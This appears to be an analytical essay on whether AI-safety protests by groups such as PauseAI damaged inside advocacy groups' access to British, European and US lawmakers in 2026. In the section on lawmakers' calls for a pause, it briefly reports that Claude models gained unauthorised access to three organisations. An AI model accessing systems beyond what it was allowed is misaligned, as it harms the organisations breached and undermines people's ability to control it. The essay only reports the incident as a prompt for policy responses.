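Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, signed this letter and also supported ControlAI's statement. In March 2026, within weeks of the London march, he co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. He is only one backbencher, but he went on helping an inside group after dealing with a protest group, which is a direct counterexample to the fear that protests damage inside groups' standing. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who tabled the amendment, has also introduced a bill against superintelligence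 that ControlAI drew up. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

### PauseAI inside the European Parliament

PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026, hosted by Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member. By the group's count, eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. PauseAI says the event led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest a tougher code of practice that could restrict AI development beyond certain capability levels.

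The group also says that another member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with it but could not act without public support. This claim comes from a donation appeal that PauseAI published a few months before its money was due to run out. It warrants caution because the appeal asked donors to fund work to build the public support that Bricmont reportedly lacked. Elsewhere, the appeal says only that she agreed and asked for more public support. In both versions, her difficulty was that too few voters seemed to care, and she explained this to a group that was holding a rally outside the same day.

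Her remark supports the protesters' theory that politicians need to see a constituency before they act. It doesn't show that a march creates one.

PauseAI's German branch claims to have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Protest groups thus sometimes do the same work as inside groups, and PauseAI may brief an official before he sees any of its protests.

### Capitol Hill three days after the firebombing

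The hardest test of access came in April 2026, when PauseAI US brought volunteers from as far away as Alaska to Washington to lobby Congress. Its invitation, *PauseCon US*, listed meetings with congressional offices and a protest outside the Capitol on 13 April. Someone had firebombed Sam Altman's home three days earlier, and reporters were asking PauseAI about the suspect's posts on its chat server, so any office that wanted to avoid the group had a good excuse.

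*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who attended in a personal capacity, reports that the organisers arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. Staff of Representative Robert Menendez and Senator Andy Kim listened to the volunteers. An aide to Representative Donald Norcross moved the author's appointment forward and brought a colleague. Representative Veronica Escobar was delayed by a vote but dropped in to say hello.

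According to the same account, not every office agreed to a meeting, and nobody in Senator Cory Booker's office was free when the volunteers called without an appointment. The author also mentions cancellations, without saying who cancelled or why. If any offices withdrew because of the firebombing, the cancellations are the most likely evidence of it, but volunteers may simply have changed their plans.

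Most of the volunteers were constituents, whom an office has an electoral reason to see, and the offices had presumably accepted the meetings before the attack. Inside groups usually lack both advantages. The representatives whose offices the author visited were all Democrats. Republican aides had more reason to care that a White House adviser was blaming "doomers" for the attack, but there is no comparable account of how Republican offices behaved that week.

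The author did not see the protest outside the Capitol attract much attention, and guessed that Washington has so many demonstrations that it has become "largely inoculated against them". This is reassuring for inside groups, because congressional staff who barely notice a protest won't hold it against those groups.

At the event, Connor Leahy, a guest speaker who campaigns against superintelligence, described one hostile reaction. A famously rude staffer had asked him, "are you the idiots who want China to win?" Leahy answered that stopping alone would be foolish and that he wanted an international deal, and the staffer apparently became more interested. The question suggests that the staffer lumped Leahy in with a group already dismissed as "idiots". But the staffer defined that group by a policy that seemed to favour China, and an inside group that proposed a pause in a well-written memo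 might have got the same response.

Another volunteer had a similar experience, according to a friend's online account. One staffer nodded for 20 minutes and promised to take his comments into account. A second staffer met with him but refused his request, saying that the country needed to innovate as much as possible and should not prioritize safety measures that got in the way.

### Insiders who chose to appear with protesters

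At Escobar's office, the MIRI employee explained the dangers of AI while PauseAI US's organising director, Felix De Simone, covered policy. The author, who had worked on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, called this perhaps the best meeting of the trip. Escobar's staff could see that the researcher and the protester were on the same side because they had arrived together.

Some organisations have made the same choice in public. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, displays PauseAI's logo alongside those of ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Institute for Family Studies. A congressional briefing pack by Torres, a volunteer, draws on material from both ControlAI and PauseAI. These groups evidently did not think associating with PauseAI would hurt them much. They may be wrong, and they are the groups least likely to worry about this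 because they already campaign in public.

The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, but it still had access to another parliament. Andrea reports that two of the institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, testified in a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk, as did the head of MIRI. ControlAI's claim of credit for the hearings is hard to check, but the testimony is on the public record.

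### Inside groups in Congress

The same month that PauseAI visited the Capitol, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. It invited Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected urgent national security questions.

Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to act and find in ten years that "the house is on fire". Robert Atkinson, who founded a think tank that usually defends the technology industry, told the lawmakers he didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room, but he still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. AP reports that many members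 were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, but it does not report anyone mentioning protesters or the attack on Altman.

Beall's invitation is only limited evidence that safety groups kept their access to lawmakers. He presented AI as a matter of competition and defence, and his Pentagon career gave him credentials that few safety advocates have. A subcommittee could welcome him and still avoid a researcher who had signed a pause letter. ControlAI is a better test because its message is much closer to the protesters'. According to lgonza, by May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. The work took little more than one full-time employee. Some of those briefings probably took place after the firebombing, but the published total does not show how many.

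### Lawmakers' calls for a pause

In the summer of 2026 some politicians went further than most inside groups and demanded a pause themselves. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In response, according to MeriTalk, 19 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August to ask for hearings with Altman and Amodei, and 23 House Democrats wrote to Amodei that day to demand details. Also on 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", Common Dreams reports.

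On the same day, police arrested 13 student activists who had occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington lobbying office. Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) says the arrests came at half past two, two hours into the occupation, so Sanders and the House Democrats are very unlikely to have drafted their letters in response to it. The arrests do not appear to have embarrassed them afterwards either, since the next month Sanders and Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator existed.

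More politicians supported slowing AI development after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and the chief executives called for a slowdown. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* quotes the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, saying Congress should act "so that we can slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a pause on frontier research. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* links the Sanders–Casar bill to warnings from Coxon and another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger.

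| Date in 2026 | Who | Demand | What prompted it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 19 House Democrats | Hearings with Altman and Amodei | Hacking incidents; fear for jobs | MeriTalk |
| 10 August | Sanders | A pause by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Hacking incidents; fear of bioweapons | Common Dreams |
| September | Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Anthropic researchers' warnings | Common Dreams |
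| September | Jeffries | Slower development | Chief executives' warnings | Formosa Deportiva |
| September | El-Sayed | A pause on frontier research | Lack of assurance that it is safe | CBS News |

PauseAI had been asking for a pause for more than three years by then, and Sanders used almost its exact name when he wrote "Pause AI development". The protests may have made the idea familiar enough for a senator to adopt, but so could the Future of Life Institute's open letter and Yudkowsky's article in Time, which both appeared before the first protest. None of the politicians in the table credited any of these; they cited what AI systems had done and what people inside the companies were saying.

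Republican leaders refused, citing competition with China rather than protesters' conduct. Johnson's office did not answer when reporters asked about the August letter. In September he rejected a request from Democrats to keep the House in session until it passed safeguards. He argued that rushing into regulation would mean "we will lose the race to China", and President Trump agreed that the country had to stay ahead. The proposals included modest rules on transparency and testing as well as Sanders's ban, so a group that had never called for a pause would have met the same resistance. Congress then left for the election campaign without passing any law on AI.

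### What the crisis of 2026 can hide

Late 2026 was a good time to ask lawmakers for meetings about AI safety, whatever they thought of the protests. The hacks, the resignations and the executives' warnings had made the subject urgent within three months. Then the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking about data centres raising their electricity bills rather than about AI causing extinction. Incoming committee chairs have nevertheless promised to investigate AI companies, and they will need people who can explain the technology to them.

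For this reason nobody can credit the protests with inside groups' access in those months. The same surge in demand could also hide some damage. Suppose an inside group's meetings rose from 40 to 60 in half a year, but would have doubled to 80 without the protests. These figures are invented. The protests would then have cost the group a quarter of its meetings:

1 − 60/80 = 0.25

But a crisis can hide only so much damage. If the protests had reduced the group's meetings by 80 per cent, demand would have had to rise to 300, an extraordinary seven and a half times the original level, to leave it with 60. A moderate loss could easily go unnoticed in such a period, but a group that officials had stopped taking seriously would be unlikely to gain meetings at all.

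ControlAI's British record is useful evidence because it ends in May 2026, before the July hacks or the American elections could have affected it. But ControlAI only started briefing lawmakers in late 2024, more than a year after PauseAI's first protest, so there is no record from before the protests to compare with. The record can show that lawmakers were willing to listen, but not whether they would have been more willing without the protests.

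The groups that place fellows in Senate offices or quietly advise agencies have the most to lose, and they have published the least about their meetings. No congressional aide or former official appears to have published an account of turning away a safety group because of a protest, but officials seldom explain such refusals.
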